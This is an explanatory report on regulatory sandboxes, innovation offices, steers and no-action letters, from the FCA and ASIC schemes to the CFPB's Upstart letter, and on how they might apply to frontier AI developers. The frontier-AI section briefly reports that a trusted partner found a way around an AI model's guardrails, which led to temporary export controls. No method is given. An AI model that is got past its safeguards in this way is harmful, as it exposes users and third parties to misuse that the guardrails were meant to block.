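# Regulatory sandboxes and pre-deployment engagement, from fintech to frontier AI

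## What sandboxes, innovation offices and pre-licence advice are

Regulators of finance, medicine, nuclear power and aviation often work with the developers of a new technology before anyone holds a licence to sell it. Some run an innovation office that answers developers' questions. Others let a firm test its product on a small number of real customers under supervision, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. A regulator may also temporarily waive a rule or tell future applicants what evidence to submit. Governments have begun to make similar arrangements with the companies that build the most capable AI models, although those companies mostly don't need a licence.

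Sandboxes, innovation offices and pre-licence advice exist because a firm with a new product does not know how existing rules will apply to it, and the regulator does not know how the product will affect its users.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, asked firms about the problems they faced before it designed the first sandbox. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), firms that already held a licence worried mainly about how the regulator would react to something new and whether it might later take enforcement action. Firms without a licence had to pay for and obtain one before they could find out whether any customer wanted the product. Providing financial services without authorisation, the UK term for a licence, is a criminal offence, as the FCA (2016) noted in a slide presentation.

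The FCA also cited estimates of the cost of this uncertainty, drawn from other industries. Work on medical technology suggested that regulatory uncertainty lengthens the time to market by about a third, at a cost of about 8% of a product's lifetime revenue. Work on biopharmaceuticals suggested that it lowers company valuations by about 15%. The FCA offered no equivalent figure for finance.

Many risks stay hidden from the regulator until a product reaches the market. Ahern (2021), in *Regulatory Lag, Regulatory Friction and Regulatory Transition as FinTech Disenablers*, describes how a regulator of financial technology (fintech) may stifle a product in its infancy by writing rules early, or lose firms to another country by waiting. A small trial lets the regulator learn before deciding. In the FCA's example, a firm offering automated investment advice could open its platform to a limited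 number of consumers while human advisers checked each recommendation before any transaction went through. The firm would learn how people use the platform and how its algorithm compares with human judgement, and few customers would be exposed if the algorithm gave bad advice.

### The instruments

An innovation office, which many regulators call an innovation hub, is a contact point that advises innovators on how existing rules apply but runs no tests. The FCA opened its Innovation Hub in 2014. Within a year, it had helped over 175 businesses, and five new businesses had obtained a licence. In Ahern's 2021 survey, innovation offices were the main form of support that EU regulators offered fintech firms, partly because offices cost less than sandboxes and reach more firms.

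A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator admits a firm to test a new product for a limited time, under supervision and agreed limits. These often include an exposure cap, which restricts the number of customers or the amount of money at risk. Places tend to be scarce because each test takes up the regulator's staff time, and Denmark's scheme takes only five participants at once. Ahern found testing periods in Europe ranging from three months in Latvia to as many as 24 in Austria.

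Regulatory relief is a temporary waiver, exemption or promise not to enforce a rule. One common form is the no-action letter, in which an agency or its staff say they do not intend to take enforcement action over conduct a firm has described. A regulator can grant relief inside or outside a sandbox.

Pre-application advice is guidance a regulator gives a developer before the developer applies for a licence or product approval. It matters most when the evidence for an application takes years to gather, as with a medicine or a nuclear reactor. A company that learns early which studies the regulator will want can avoid running the wrong ones.

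Pre-deployment evaluation, a practice specific to AI, is the testing of a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. A developer can do it alone or give outsiders access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Testers examine what the model can do rather than whether its developer complies with a rule, and there may be no rule that applies.

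| Instrument | What the firm gets | What the regulator or government gets | Is a rule suspended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation office | An answer on how existing rules apply | Early notice of new products and of rules that fit them badly | No |
| Regulatory sandbox | A supervised trial, usually with real customers | Evidence from the trial | Only where the scheme adds relief |
| Regulatory relief | Freedom from a rule, or from the threat of enforcement, for a time | A chance to attach conditions and watch the result | Yes, with a waiver or exemption; a no-action letter leaves the rule in force |
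| Pre-application advice | Early knowledge of the evidence that an application needs | A better-prepared application | No |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Outside tests of its model | Knowledge of what the model can do before the public has it | No |

### Advice within the law and departures from it

A regulator can offer a firm advice, which does not change the law, or relief, which changes what the firm may do or the consequences it faces for doing it. The FCA's plans for its sandbox contained much less relief than its description of the scheme suggests. It called the sandbox a "safe space" for testing "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences", which encouraged the common association of sandboxes with relief.

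The FCA proposed four tools of its own for the sandbox that other countries later copied. The first was restricted authorisation, a real licence with requirements scaled down to fit the test. The second was individual guidance, in which the FCA would interpret a rule for one firm and undertake not to act against it if it followed the interpretation. The third was a no-action letter, which the FCA could issue only if it was reasonably satisfied that the test did not breach its requirements. The letter would not limit the firm's liability to its customers. The fourth, a waiver, was the only tool that would let a firm do something the rules forbade. To grant one, the FCA had to be satisfied that the rule was unduly burdensome for the firm or would not achieve its purpose, and that waiving it would not adversely affect the FCA's objectives. The FCA could not waive requirements that came from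 EU law, which then bound the UK.

Authors disagree on whether a scheme that relaxes no rules counts as a sandbox. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, defines a sandbox as a real-world trial "without some of the usual rules applying", and *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) adopts this definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* says that sandboxes "usually" combine oversight with reduced enforcement. The OECD's definition, quoted in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025), requires only "controlled experiments with selected participants over defined periods of time". Ahern reports that commentators still disagree about how far a sandbox should relax rules, if at all, and that more traditional regulators are not open to relaxing them.

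Practice is just as mixed. Among the AI schemes that the Future of Privacy Forum describes, Utah's can exempt a company from state law for up to two years, cap its fines and give it time to correct a breach. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, gives participants advice. Singapore brings together model developers, companies that build on the models and outside testers to work out common methods of evaluation, which is quite different from a market trial. The EU AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes, but these cannot relax legal rules. Several of the best-known schemes would not count as sandboxes if relief were essential, so it makes more sense to treat the supervised test as the core of a sandbox and relief as optional.

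The distinction still matters to a firm deciding whether to apply. If a rule forbids its product, the firm needs relief from the rule or a change in the law, because advice can only confirm the prohibition. If the firm is just unsure what the rule means, an innovation office may answer the question sooner and without the cost of a trial.

### Origin and spread

Sir Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, modelled the idea on clinical trials. After his office recommended a sandbox for finance in 2015, the Treasury asked the FCA whether one could work. The FCA announced its plans in November 2015, opened for applications in June 2016 and admitted its first firms later that year, so some accounts date the first sandbox to 2015 and others to 2016. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, the sandbox received 146 applications for its first two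 cohorts and supported 50 firms.

Other countries followed quickly. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to Hellmann and colleagues. Ahern counted eight EU member states in 2021 that ran a fintech sandbox or had passed rules to set one up, and listed 19 for 2024, about 70% of members. Newer schemes reach beyond finance. In 2025 the Datasphere Initiative counted more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or other technology, 31 of them national schemes focused on AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

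This growth is weak evidence that sandboxes work, because a government may open one to attract fintech companies, regardless of what the tests achieve. Countries compete for these companies, and Ahern describes a sandbox as a sign that a jurisdiction wants their business.

### Frontier developers and the missing licence

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A model stops being a frontier model once newer models are far enough ahead of it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders in the United States. It also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as developers of frontier models, along with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

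A law has to define more precisely which companies it covers. New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety and transparency law, applies to "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in annual revenue, The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act*. Anthropic has proposed federal rules that would apply to developers of very large models if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or have an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Both tests cover companies far larger than the start-ups the FCA built its sandbox for.

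Such a company generally needs no licence to release a model in the United States, the UK or the EU. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order covers models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified process. Under one clause, nothing in the section on the framework authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

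Congress had not filled the gap by late November 2026. Tam's *United States* lists several bipartisan proposals for compulsory audits and pre-deployment evaluations, but none had become law. The states have gone further, but the laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York also requires large developers to identify themselves to the state by registering by 1 January 2027, but this requirement does not make them seek approval for each new model.

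The EU's AI Act takes a product-safety approach even to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that filters job applicants. The provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, draw up a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. As Ahern explains, the Act does not require a public authority to evaluate and authorise these systems. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, but they do not need a licence either. The UK has no general licensing law for AI models.

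The main exception came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with extra guardrails for public use. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the order required the company to suspend use by all foreign nationals, including its own employees, and that Anthropic disabled customer access to both models. The government acted after a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, said it had found a way around Fable's guardrails. Anthropic replied that the bypasses were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard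 Lutnick wrote that exporting the models no longer required a licence and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models.

During the same weeks, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress concludes from these events that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. Its case is strong on one point, because the government showed developers that it could take a model off the market. But a working licensing system also has criteria that applicants can read and ask about. Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in mid-October that it was still unpublished and that there was no public answer on which models it covered. Developers can therefore negotiate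 with officials, but they have no published standard to seek advice on.

The comparison with finance becomes difficult here because the fintech sandbox depends on the licence. A start-up accepts supervision because it cannot lawfully serve customers without permission, and the regulator has requirements that it can explain, scale down or occasionally waive. A frontier developer can usually release its model without asking anyone, so a government can rarely offer permission in exchange for an early look. Such a company also has ample legal advice of its own. Ahern observed that large technology companies entering finance may not need a sandbox's help even where the rules do bind them. Pre-licence advice for frontier AI, where there is no licence, therefore raises the questions of what a developer would gain from taking part and what a government could do if the tests went badly.

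## How a fintech sandbox works, from application to exit

A firm goes through the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sandbox in four steps: application, selection, testing and exit. As an example, an invented firm called Keystone promises people who are moving house that it will sell their old home within 90 days. If it fails, it lends them 95% of the home's market value without interest so they can still move. The figures are also invented, but a real firm tested this service in the sandbox's first year, as the FCA reported in 2017.

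### Application

Applying to the FCA's sandbox is free. According to its 2022 guide, the FCA expects applicants to have built a version of their product, recruited a core team and raised the money for the test. It suggests its advice services to firms still working out their business model.

On the form, Keystone describes its service, explains why it needs the sandbox and proposes a testing plan. Under the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, the plan should include a timeline, measures of success, a risk assessment, safeguards for customers and a strategy for ending the test. It should also limit the test's length and its number of customers or transactions. Keystone proposes a six-month test with 20 homes. It will sign up customers only in the first three months, so that every 90-day deadline falls within the test, and will consider the test a success if it sells at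 least 16 homes on time.

### Selection

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* sets out five conditions, and a firm has to meet all of them.

| Criterion | What the FCA looks for | Keystone's case |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | A service for the UK market that the FCA regulates or that regulated firms may use | It lends to UK homeowners |
| Genuine innovation | Few or no comparable products | No competitor guarantees a sale in this way |
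| Consumer benefit | A better deal for customers, with the risks to them addressed | Customers can move without waiting for a buyer |
| Need for support | A product that fits existing rules badly, or a full licence that would be too costly for a short test | It wants to know whether people will buy the guarantee before it seeks a full licence |
| Readiness | A developed testing plan, enough resources, adequate safeguards and redress for customers | It has a plan, funding and a way to compensate customers |

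The sandbox team first decides, usually within 2 to 3 weeks, whether the application deserves a full assessment. A firm that fails at this stage gets no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. The remaining applications go to a panel of senior FCA staff, who aim to decide within another 8 to 12 weeks, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*.

Large companies find it harder to show that they need support, because the FCA counts it against applicants if they have substantial compliance resources or a dedicated supervisor who could answer their question. Some have still taken part, including Barclays, NatWest and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to McKee and Troullinou (2022) in *Innovation*. But frontier developers would have trouble meeting this criterion if an AI regulator copied it.

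### Testing

Once the FCA accepts Keystone, it assigns the firm a case officer, and Keystone and the case officer spend about four weeks preparing the test. The case officer helps Keystone understand which rules apply, brings in specialists from other parts of the FCA and works out safeguards. The FCA also reviews the firm's technology and its resilience to cyberattacks.

Keystone needs a licence before it serves its first customer because its loans are a regulated activity. It applies for restricted authorisation, the scaled-down licence, which covers only the activities in the testing plan. The FCA may also restrict the number or type of customers, in this case to the owners of 20 homes. Keystone still pays the full licence fee and must have its capital in place before the FCA grants the authorisation. Almost all the start-ups in the first two rounds needed restricted authorisation, which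 made it the tool the FCA used most.

The FCA adds safeguards to suit each product. It required the real house-sale firm to hold enough extra capital to cover every loan it had committed to make. If Keystone's 20 homes were worth £300,000 each, each loan would be £285,000, and Keystone would need up to £5.7 million in extra capital. This requirement could limit the test more than the licence does. In many tests of money transfers through digital currencies, the FCA required firms to guarantee a full refund if the money was lost.

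Tests normally last about six months. The case officer remains the firm's main contact, and the sandbox team monitors progress. Customers who have given informed consent should receive information about the test and the compensation available to them, including if the firm fails.

### Exit

Keystone has three months after the test to submit an exit report (the FCA calls it a final testing report) on the test's aim and results. If it wants to continue, it applies for a variation of permission to turn its restricted licence into a full one. Most firms with a restricted authorisation in the first round later obtained full authorisation.

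A firm may also change its product or give up. The FCA requires every participant to have a plan for closing the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. Keystone, for example, could stop taking new customers but would have to honour the guarantees it had already sold. One firm in the sandbox's first year used its exit plan because too few customers signed up.

The real house-sale firm found more demand than it expected and changed its prices in response to customers' comments. The FCA's published account leaves out how often homes sold within 90 days, although this was one of the things the firm set out to test.

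A firm finishes its test nine to ten months after applying if every stage runs to schedule and the licence application causes no delay. It can also return to the sandbox later. Amplifi, which uses AI to make financial and legal disclosures clearer, tested in 2022–23 and was accepted again in 2026, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*.

### Who gets in

The FCA (2026) answered a freedom-of-information request with the number of applications and acceptances since the sandbox opened. The percentages are calculated from those figures.

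| Round or period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort 1 (July 2016) | 69 | 24 | 35% |
| Cohort 2 (January 2017) | 77 | 31 | 40% |
| Cohort 3 (June 2017) | 61 | 18 | 30% |
| Cohort 4 (July 2018) | 69 | 29 | 42% |
| Cohort 5 (April 2019) | 99 | 29 | 29% |
| Cohort 6 (July 2020) | 68 | 22 | 32% |
| Cohort 7 (June 2021) | 58 | 13 | 22% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
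| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The FCA originally admitted firms in cohorts, groups that applied in the same window and tested over the same period. It accepted a third of applicants across the seven cohorts. In August 2021 it began taking applications all year round. The recorded acceptance rate then fell sharply, but the figures may exaggerate the fall, because the FCA publishes a firm's name only once testing begins and some applications may have been awaiting a decision when it compiled the numbers. The early figures are slightly uncertain too. In 2017 the FCA counted 50 acceptances in the first two cohorts, and it now counts 55.

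Applications rose by 173% in 2025/26, to 142, while the number of firms admitted fell from 16 to 14. Payments and digital assets accounted for 41% of applications, and the FCA's *Theme 4* links this partly to a new licensing regime for crypto firms, due to open to applicants in September 2026. The FCA gives priority to firms that can apply for a licence within three months.

In 2025/26, the FCA most often refused applications because the firm did not need the sandbox (59% of refusals) or its product was not genuinely innovative (58%). An application can fail on both. The FCA often turns down personal finance apps, peer-to-peer lending and "buy now, pay later" credit because the market already has plenty of them. It now says the same of many payment and remittance services, although it tested several in the first year. It also refuses firms that mainly want its endorsement.

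Under the all-year scheme, firms test different products at different times, which makes their results hard for the FCA to compare. The FCA plans to use more cohorts from 2026, so that several firms can test the same policy proposal together. It has started with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value.

### Australia's licence exemption

Australia tried a sandbox with much less selection. In December 2016 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which licenses financial firms, began to let firms test without a licence if they notified it first, met standard conditions and stayed within exposure caps. ASIC didn't ask whether the product was new or good for consumers, but it could withdraw the exemption if a firm behaved badly.

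The Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox replaced this scheme in September 2020. It still exempts firms from the licence, for up to 24 months, but applicants must now show that their product is innovative and that its public benefit outweighs any harm. According to ASIC's *INFO 248 Enhanced regulatory sandbox*, ASIC normally decides from the paperwork alone, and it has 30 days to decide. If it doesn't reply in time, the exemption starts automatically.

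The main limits are the same for every firm:

- Each retail client may commit at most A$10,000 to certain products, such as listed shares and simple investment funds.
- All clients together may commit at most A$5 million, including what they commit to related companies and in earlier tests.
- A loan must be for more than A$2,000 and less than A$25,000, over no more than four years.

A firm that goes over an exposure cap automatically loses the exemption, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2020). A firm using the exemption must also belong to the national complaints scheme, tell its customers that it has no licence, and normally hold insurance against claims.

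Few firms have used the exemption. The Australian Treasury's *Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) counts 103 applications since 2020, of which ASIC accepted 19. ASIC refused 48 for incomplete information, 22 for poor risk management and 14 because the firm or product was ineligible. So Australia does select firms individually, though with much less contact than in the UK.

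The difference grows once the test starts. Participants have no licence, so ASIC does not supervise them, and they have no duty to report to it. ASIC asked them for progress reports anyway and received none. This approach saves ASIC a lot of staff time, but it also means ASIC learns little about the products and may not notice when a firm breaks the conditions.

The reviewer, Maha El Dimachki, recommended replacing the exemption with a scheme in which ASIC sets conditions for each firm, follows its progress and considers the results when the firm applies for a licence. The Australian Government's *Government response to the Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (September 2026) accepted this and promised to repeal the current law, but gave no date.

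### How an exposure cap limits losses

If a test has *N* customers and each can lose at most *c*, the total direct loss can't exceed *N* × *c*. Under the Australian limits, 500 customers who each commit the full A$10,000 reach the total cap of A$5 million. If each commits A$1,000, the firm can serve 5,000 customers for the same maximum loss. The limit holds even if a single software fault hits everyone at once, so the regulator doesn't need to know how likely the product is to fail. This makes caps very useful for new products, which lack good data on failures.

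The calculation depends on three assumptions, which are reasonable for a small money transfer but fail for many other products.

Losses must be additive, meaning that the total harm is just the sum of what the participants lose. A test that harms outsiders breaks this assumption. For example, if a payment app fails to pay its users' rent, their landlords lose money too.

Each customer's loss must also have a limit, and *c* must include everything the customer could lose during the whole test. Keystone's customers might pay only a small fee, but someone who agreed to buy a new house because of the guarantee could lose far more if Keystone then failed to lend. The Australian cap has a similar gap for insurance, because ASIC counts the premiums customers pay. A customer who pays A$800 for the wrong policy uses up A$800 of the cap but could be left without cover for a whole house.

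Finally, money must be able to make up for the harm, and someone must have the money. ASIC considers an insurance policy adequate if it covers at least A$1 million in total. If customers lost the full A$5 million because the firm broke the law, the minimum policy would cover a fifth of the loss. Money can't fully undo some harms, such as a leak of personal data.

A cap on the number of users would therefore give much weaker protection with a frontier model, because a user who carries out a cyberattack with it can harm any number of people who never signed up for the test.

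### Where the process breaks down

Some sandboxes attract very few suitable firms. Singapore's opened in 2016 and had accepted only twelve participants about five years later, according to Didenko (2021). In Australia, no established financial institution has applied to the current scheme. A firm cannot use it to test a service that its licence already covers, and a large bank's licence covers most of what the bank would want to test.

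Low numbers can be harmless, however, because some interested firms may not need a test. Money Management's *Just five firms using ASIC’s sandbox* reported that, when only five firms were using the earlier Australian sandbox, ASIC officials said they had been able to tell some enquirers that other exemptions already covered their business.

A test can also be too small to reveal a problem. *The UK's FCA Regulatory Sandbox Shows Mixed Results* (Anderson, 2017) summarises a criticism by the Financial Times blog FT Alphaville that some of the FCA's early tests of distributed ledgers, the shared databases behind digital currencies, were too small to be informative. If a fault affects each customer independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once among *N* customers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A fault that affects one customer in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing in a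 test with 500 customers, and the firm would need about 3,000 customers for a 95% chance. Even a fault that affects one in 20 has a 36% chance of going unseen among Keystone's 20 customers.

Exposure caps make this worse, because a lower *N* reduces both the possible loss and the chance of finding the fault. The regulator can partly avoid this conflict by lowering *c* instead. Under Australia's A$5 million cap, a firm could test with 3,000 customers if each committed no more than about A$1,670. But customers may behave differently with larger sums.

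Many firms struggle to start a test. Nine of the 50 firms the FCA accepted in its first year never tested, some because they could not secure the partners they needed. Deloitte (2018) interviewed participants and found that most start-ups underestimated the time and resources needed to prepare. FF News reported from the same research that firms also had difficulty finding willing customers.

Getting a bank account was a particular obstacle. The FCA saw banks refuse several firms in the first two cohorts, especially those that used distributed ledgers or wanted to offer payments or electronic money. A firm without an account may be unable to meet the conditions for even a restricted authorisation, so a bank can in effect keep it out of a test that the regulator has approved.

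Testing in several countries at once proved harder still. The FCA leads an international network of regulators that invited firms to apply for cross-border tests in 2019. McKee and Troullinou report that 44 firms applied, some to as many as 14 regulators, and that eight were admitted but only two reached testing. The others could not satisfy all the regulators in time, partly because some countries admitted only firms that already had a licence or a licensed partner.

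A scaled-down licence doesn't help a small firm that still can't meet the basic requirements. Several early participants wanted to underwrite insurance or run trading venues, but many could not meet the capital and other requirements even for a test. Some would-be insurers could instead sell an established insurer's policies as intermediaries. The FCA no longer accepts tests of insurance underwriting, deposit-taking or these trading venues.

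In Australia, the difficulty comes when firms leave the sandbox. A participant applies for a licence on the same terms as any other newcomer, and ASIC's licensing staff have not taken its test into account. The participant cannot extend the 24-month test period, even if it is still waiting for ASIC's decision. Of the 16 firms that had left the scheme by the time of the 2026 review, one had obtained a financial services licence and 12 appeared to have closed. Most of those that carried on did so as representatives of a licensed company, which is cheaper and quicker than getting their own licence.

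## Advice and relief without a supervised test

Firms that don't need a test can ask an innovation office for advice or seek relief such as a no-action letter. Both save the regulator the work of supervising a test, but without a test there is usually no cap on exposure.

### How an innovation office handles an enquiry

The FCA's advice service, Innovation Pathways, is free to apply for. According to the FCA's *Apply to Innovation Pathways*, applicants go through the same two checks as sandbox applicants, on the same timetable. Firms save time afterwards because they can receive advice without obtaining a restricted licence or finding customers.

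The eligibility criteria have the same five headings as the sandbox's, but the FCA looks for different things under two of them. To count as ready, a firm needs a specific question that it has already tried to answer, though its product can still be just an idea. The FCA's *Innovation Pathways eligibility criteria* gives the example of a firm that has worked out which regulated activities might apply to it and formed a view on each. A firm that asks the FCA to identify every rule it must follow, or to help draft its compliance manual, is likely to be turned away. To show that it needs support, a firm should have a question that its existing supervisor, if it has one, can't answer.

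Once the FCA accepts a firm, a case manager decides at the first meeting what help the firm needs. The simplest help is signposting, or pointing the firm to existing rules and guidance. The FCA's specialists can also give an informal steer, which is their view of how a particular rule applies to the firm's product. Support usually lasts about six months.

The questions can be narrow. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* describes Laka, a bicycle insurer whose customers pay at the end of each month for the claims the group made, up to a fixed maximum. Laka did not know whether it would legally count as an insurance agent or a consumer finance business. The FCA's steer identified which regulated activities applied, so Laka could apply for the right restricted licence before it entered the sandbox. It now has a full licence. Currensea, which offers a travel card linked to the customer's bank account,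 asked only whether its card counted as credit or debit. Finexos, which planned to use machine learning to judge what borrowers could afford, asked whether it needed a licence and for which activities.

When a firm is ready to apply for a licence, the FCA's licensing team takes over. Innovation Pathways can arrange a meeting before the application and help the firm get a case officer after it. Firms can also approach the licensing team directly through the pre-application support service (PASS). PASS meetings are free and open to new applicants, licensed firms that want to expand and firms that want a rule waived, according to the FCA's *Pre-application support service (PASS)*. Where possible, the officer who meets the firm also assesses its application.

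These meetings have no formal consequences, but they carry some risk. Regulation Tomorrow's *What Is PASS and who should use it?* (2026) warns that the FCA is likely to look unfavourably on an application if a meeting revealed a serious problem and the firm didn't address it. A firm with a weakness it can't fix therefore has a reason to avoid these meetings.

PASS has grown as the FCA has tried to speed up licensing. FF News' *Support for Innovative Products and New Firms* reported that 80 wholesale firms, which serve businesses rather than the public, had used the meetings in a year. The FCA also planned to tell more applicants that it was "minded to approve" them, so they could raise money before getting a licence. It has closed Innovation Pathways to new crypto applications ahead of the new licensing regime, which it expects to start in October 2027. In July 2026 it began offering crypto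 firms PASS meetings instead. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the meetings also help the FCA estimate how many applications to expect.

### Whether a firm can rely on a steer

An informal steer gives a firm useful information but almost no legal protection. Under the FCA's *Disclaimer* for steers, the firm relies on the steer at its own risk and can still face FCA enforcement action. The FCA may change its view because new facts emerge, the law changes, it reconsiders the same facts, or another member of staff disagrees.

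Written individual guidance protects firms much more than steers do. Under *SUP 9 Individual guidance*, a chapter of the FCA's rulebook, the regulator treats a firm that follows such guidance as having complied with the rule in question. Steers carry a disclaimer that removes this assurance.

| Question | Informal steer | Written individual guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Can the firm rely on it in dealings with the FCA? | No | Yes, in the circumstances that the guidance covers |
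| Can the FCA change its mind? | Yes, even if the facts are the same | The assurance lasts only while the guidance is current |
| What if the facts or the rule change? | The FCA may change its view, and the firm should report facts that could affect it | The guidance stops applying once its premises no longer hold, and the firm can ask again |
| Does it bind courts or limit customers' rights? | No | No |

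Suppose the FCA suggests in a steer that a firm's lending app doesn't need a licence, and the firm signs up 1,000 borrowers. If the FCA later decides that the app did need one, the firm may have been breaking the law since its first loan, and a court could refuse to enforce its loan agreements.

Firms still ask for steers because they are quicker. Reichman reported in *FCA offers advisers 'informal steer' on simplified advice* that, when the innovation office opened in 2014, the FCA said steers would arrive sooner than individual guidance. One reason is that senior management doesn't have to endorse them. A quick answer was probably enough for Laka, which was about to discuss its licence with the FCA anyway. A firm whose business depends on the answer has more reason to ask for written guidance.

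A steer also helps only the firm that asked for it. The firm can show the steer to its lawyers and auditors, but needs the FCA's permission to show it to anyone else and can't present it as an endorsement. Other firms with the same question have to ask the FCA themselves unless it publishes general guidance.

### Cost and reach compared with sandboxes

By the end of 2023 the FCA had accepted 735 of 2,000 applications to Innovation Pathways, its advice service, and 172 of 629 to the sandbox. Innovation Pathways started about two years earlier, but it also accepted more firms per year, roughly 80 compared with 23 for the sandbox.

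International studies also suggest that innovation offices cost less than sandboxes. The UN Secretary-General's Special Advocate for inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* in 2019. It concluded that regulators could resolve most questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test, and that an innovation office might achieve similar results for less money. A 2019 survey by the World Bank and CGAP, a partnership that promotes financial services for poor people, found that running a sandbox could cost more than $1 million.

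These comparisons measure how many firms a regulator helps and what it spends, but not what it learns. An innovation office could tell Laka which licence it needed, but finding out whether cyclists would understand a bill that changes every month would take a trial with real customers.

### The Upstart no-action letter

Upstart runs an online lending platform whose machine-learning model helps decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. The model considers facts such as the applicant's education and job history as well as credit scores. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A model that is not given applicants' race can still reject one racial group more often, for example because levels of education differ between groups. In its application to renew the letter, Upstart (2020) explained that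 lenders did not know how much analysis they needed to show that such a model was lawful.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces the act, adopted a policy on no-action letters in February 2016. It expected only one to three usable applications a year. Banking associations objected that the letters would be narrow and that firms couldn't rely on them for compliance, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2016). The CFPB issued just one letter under this policy, to Upstart, in September 2017.

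In the letter, CFPB (2017) staff wrote that they had "no present intention" to recommend action against Upstart under the act over the model described in its request. The letter lasted three years and covered only Upstart's use of this model for one type of loan. It did not declare the model lawful or bind courts or other agencies. Staff could revoke it at any time and for any reason. If Upstart had described the facts inaccurately, the letter would not apply, and staff could recommend action over the company's past conduct.

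In return, Upstart agreed to follow a confidential compliance plan and reported to the CFPB every quarter. It compared its model with a hypothetical traditional model, which used standard credit data and no machine learning, and tested whether its own model produced larger differences between groups than that model did. In the comparison it reported in 2020, "near-prime" borrowers are those with middling credit scores (620 to 660), and the annual percentage rate (APR) is the yearly cost of a loan.

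| Upstart's model compared with the traditional model | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 27% more | 44% more |
| APR | 3.57 percentage points lower | 4.79 points lower |
| Near-prime applicants approved | 95% more | 105% more |
| APR for near-prime borrowers | 5.42 points lower | 6.93 points lower |

The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* added that Upstart's tests found no disparities for minority, female or older applicants that required further analysis under the plan.

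These results are encouraging but weak evidence. Upstart ran the analyses and built the comparison model, and the CFPB did not replicate the work. Because the plan was confidential, outsiders could not tell how large a disparity had to be to require further analysis. The comparison also used Upstart's applicants, who may differ from those of an ordinary bank.

The published terms of the 2017 letter did not limit how many people could borrow. In 2021, when Upstart had a second letter, its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion through the platform, according to the CFPB. If the model had discriminated, the harm could have been far larger than in any of the capped trials in Australia or the UK. A reporting condition can help an agency notice such harm but, unlike a cap, can't limit it in advance.

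The CFPB issued the second letter on 30 November 2020, for another three years. Upstart agreed to more testing and reporting, and it had to tell the CFPB about significant changes to the model before making them. This notice requirement led to the letter's early end. On 13 April 2022 Upstart notified the CFPB that it wanted to add a large number of new variables, and the CFPB asked for more time to review them. Upstart then asked for the letter to expire early, on 30 May, as Consumer Finance Monitor (2022) reported. According to Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022), the company said it had to keep its models accurate during a period of significant economic change. The CFPB announced the end of the letter on 8 June, which left Upstart free to change its model without a review.

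The letter was a poor fit for a product that changed so often. By 2020 the model used more than 800 variables and had gone through nine major versions in about six years. An agency that reviews every significant change slows the firm down, but one that doesn't may soon be promising not to act over a model it has never examined. Any agency that offered similar letters to AI developers would have the same problem, because those developers also update their models frequently.

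Upstart could also give up the letter whenever it liked, which would end the CFPB's conditions. No law required it to have a letter, so giving it up somewhat reduced its legal certainty but did not stop it lending.

### The CFPB's policy since 2019

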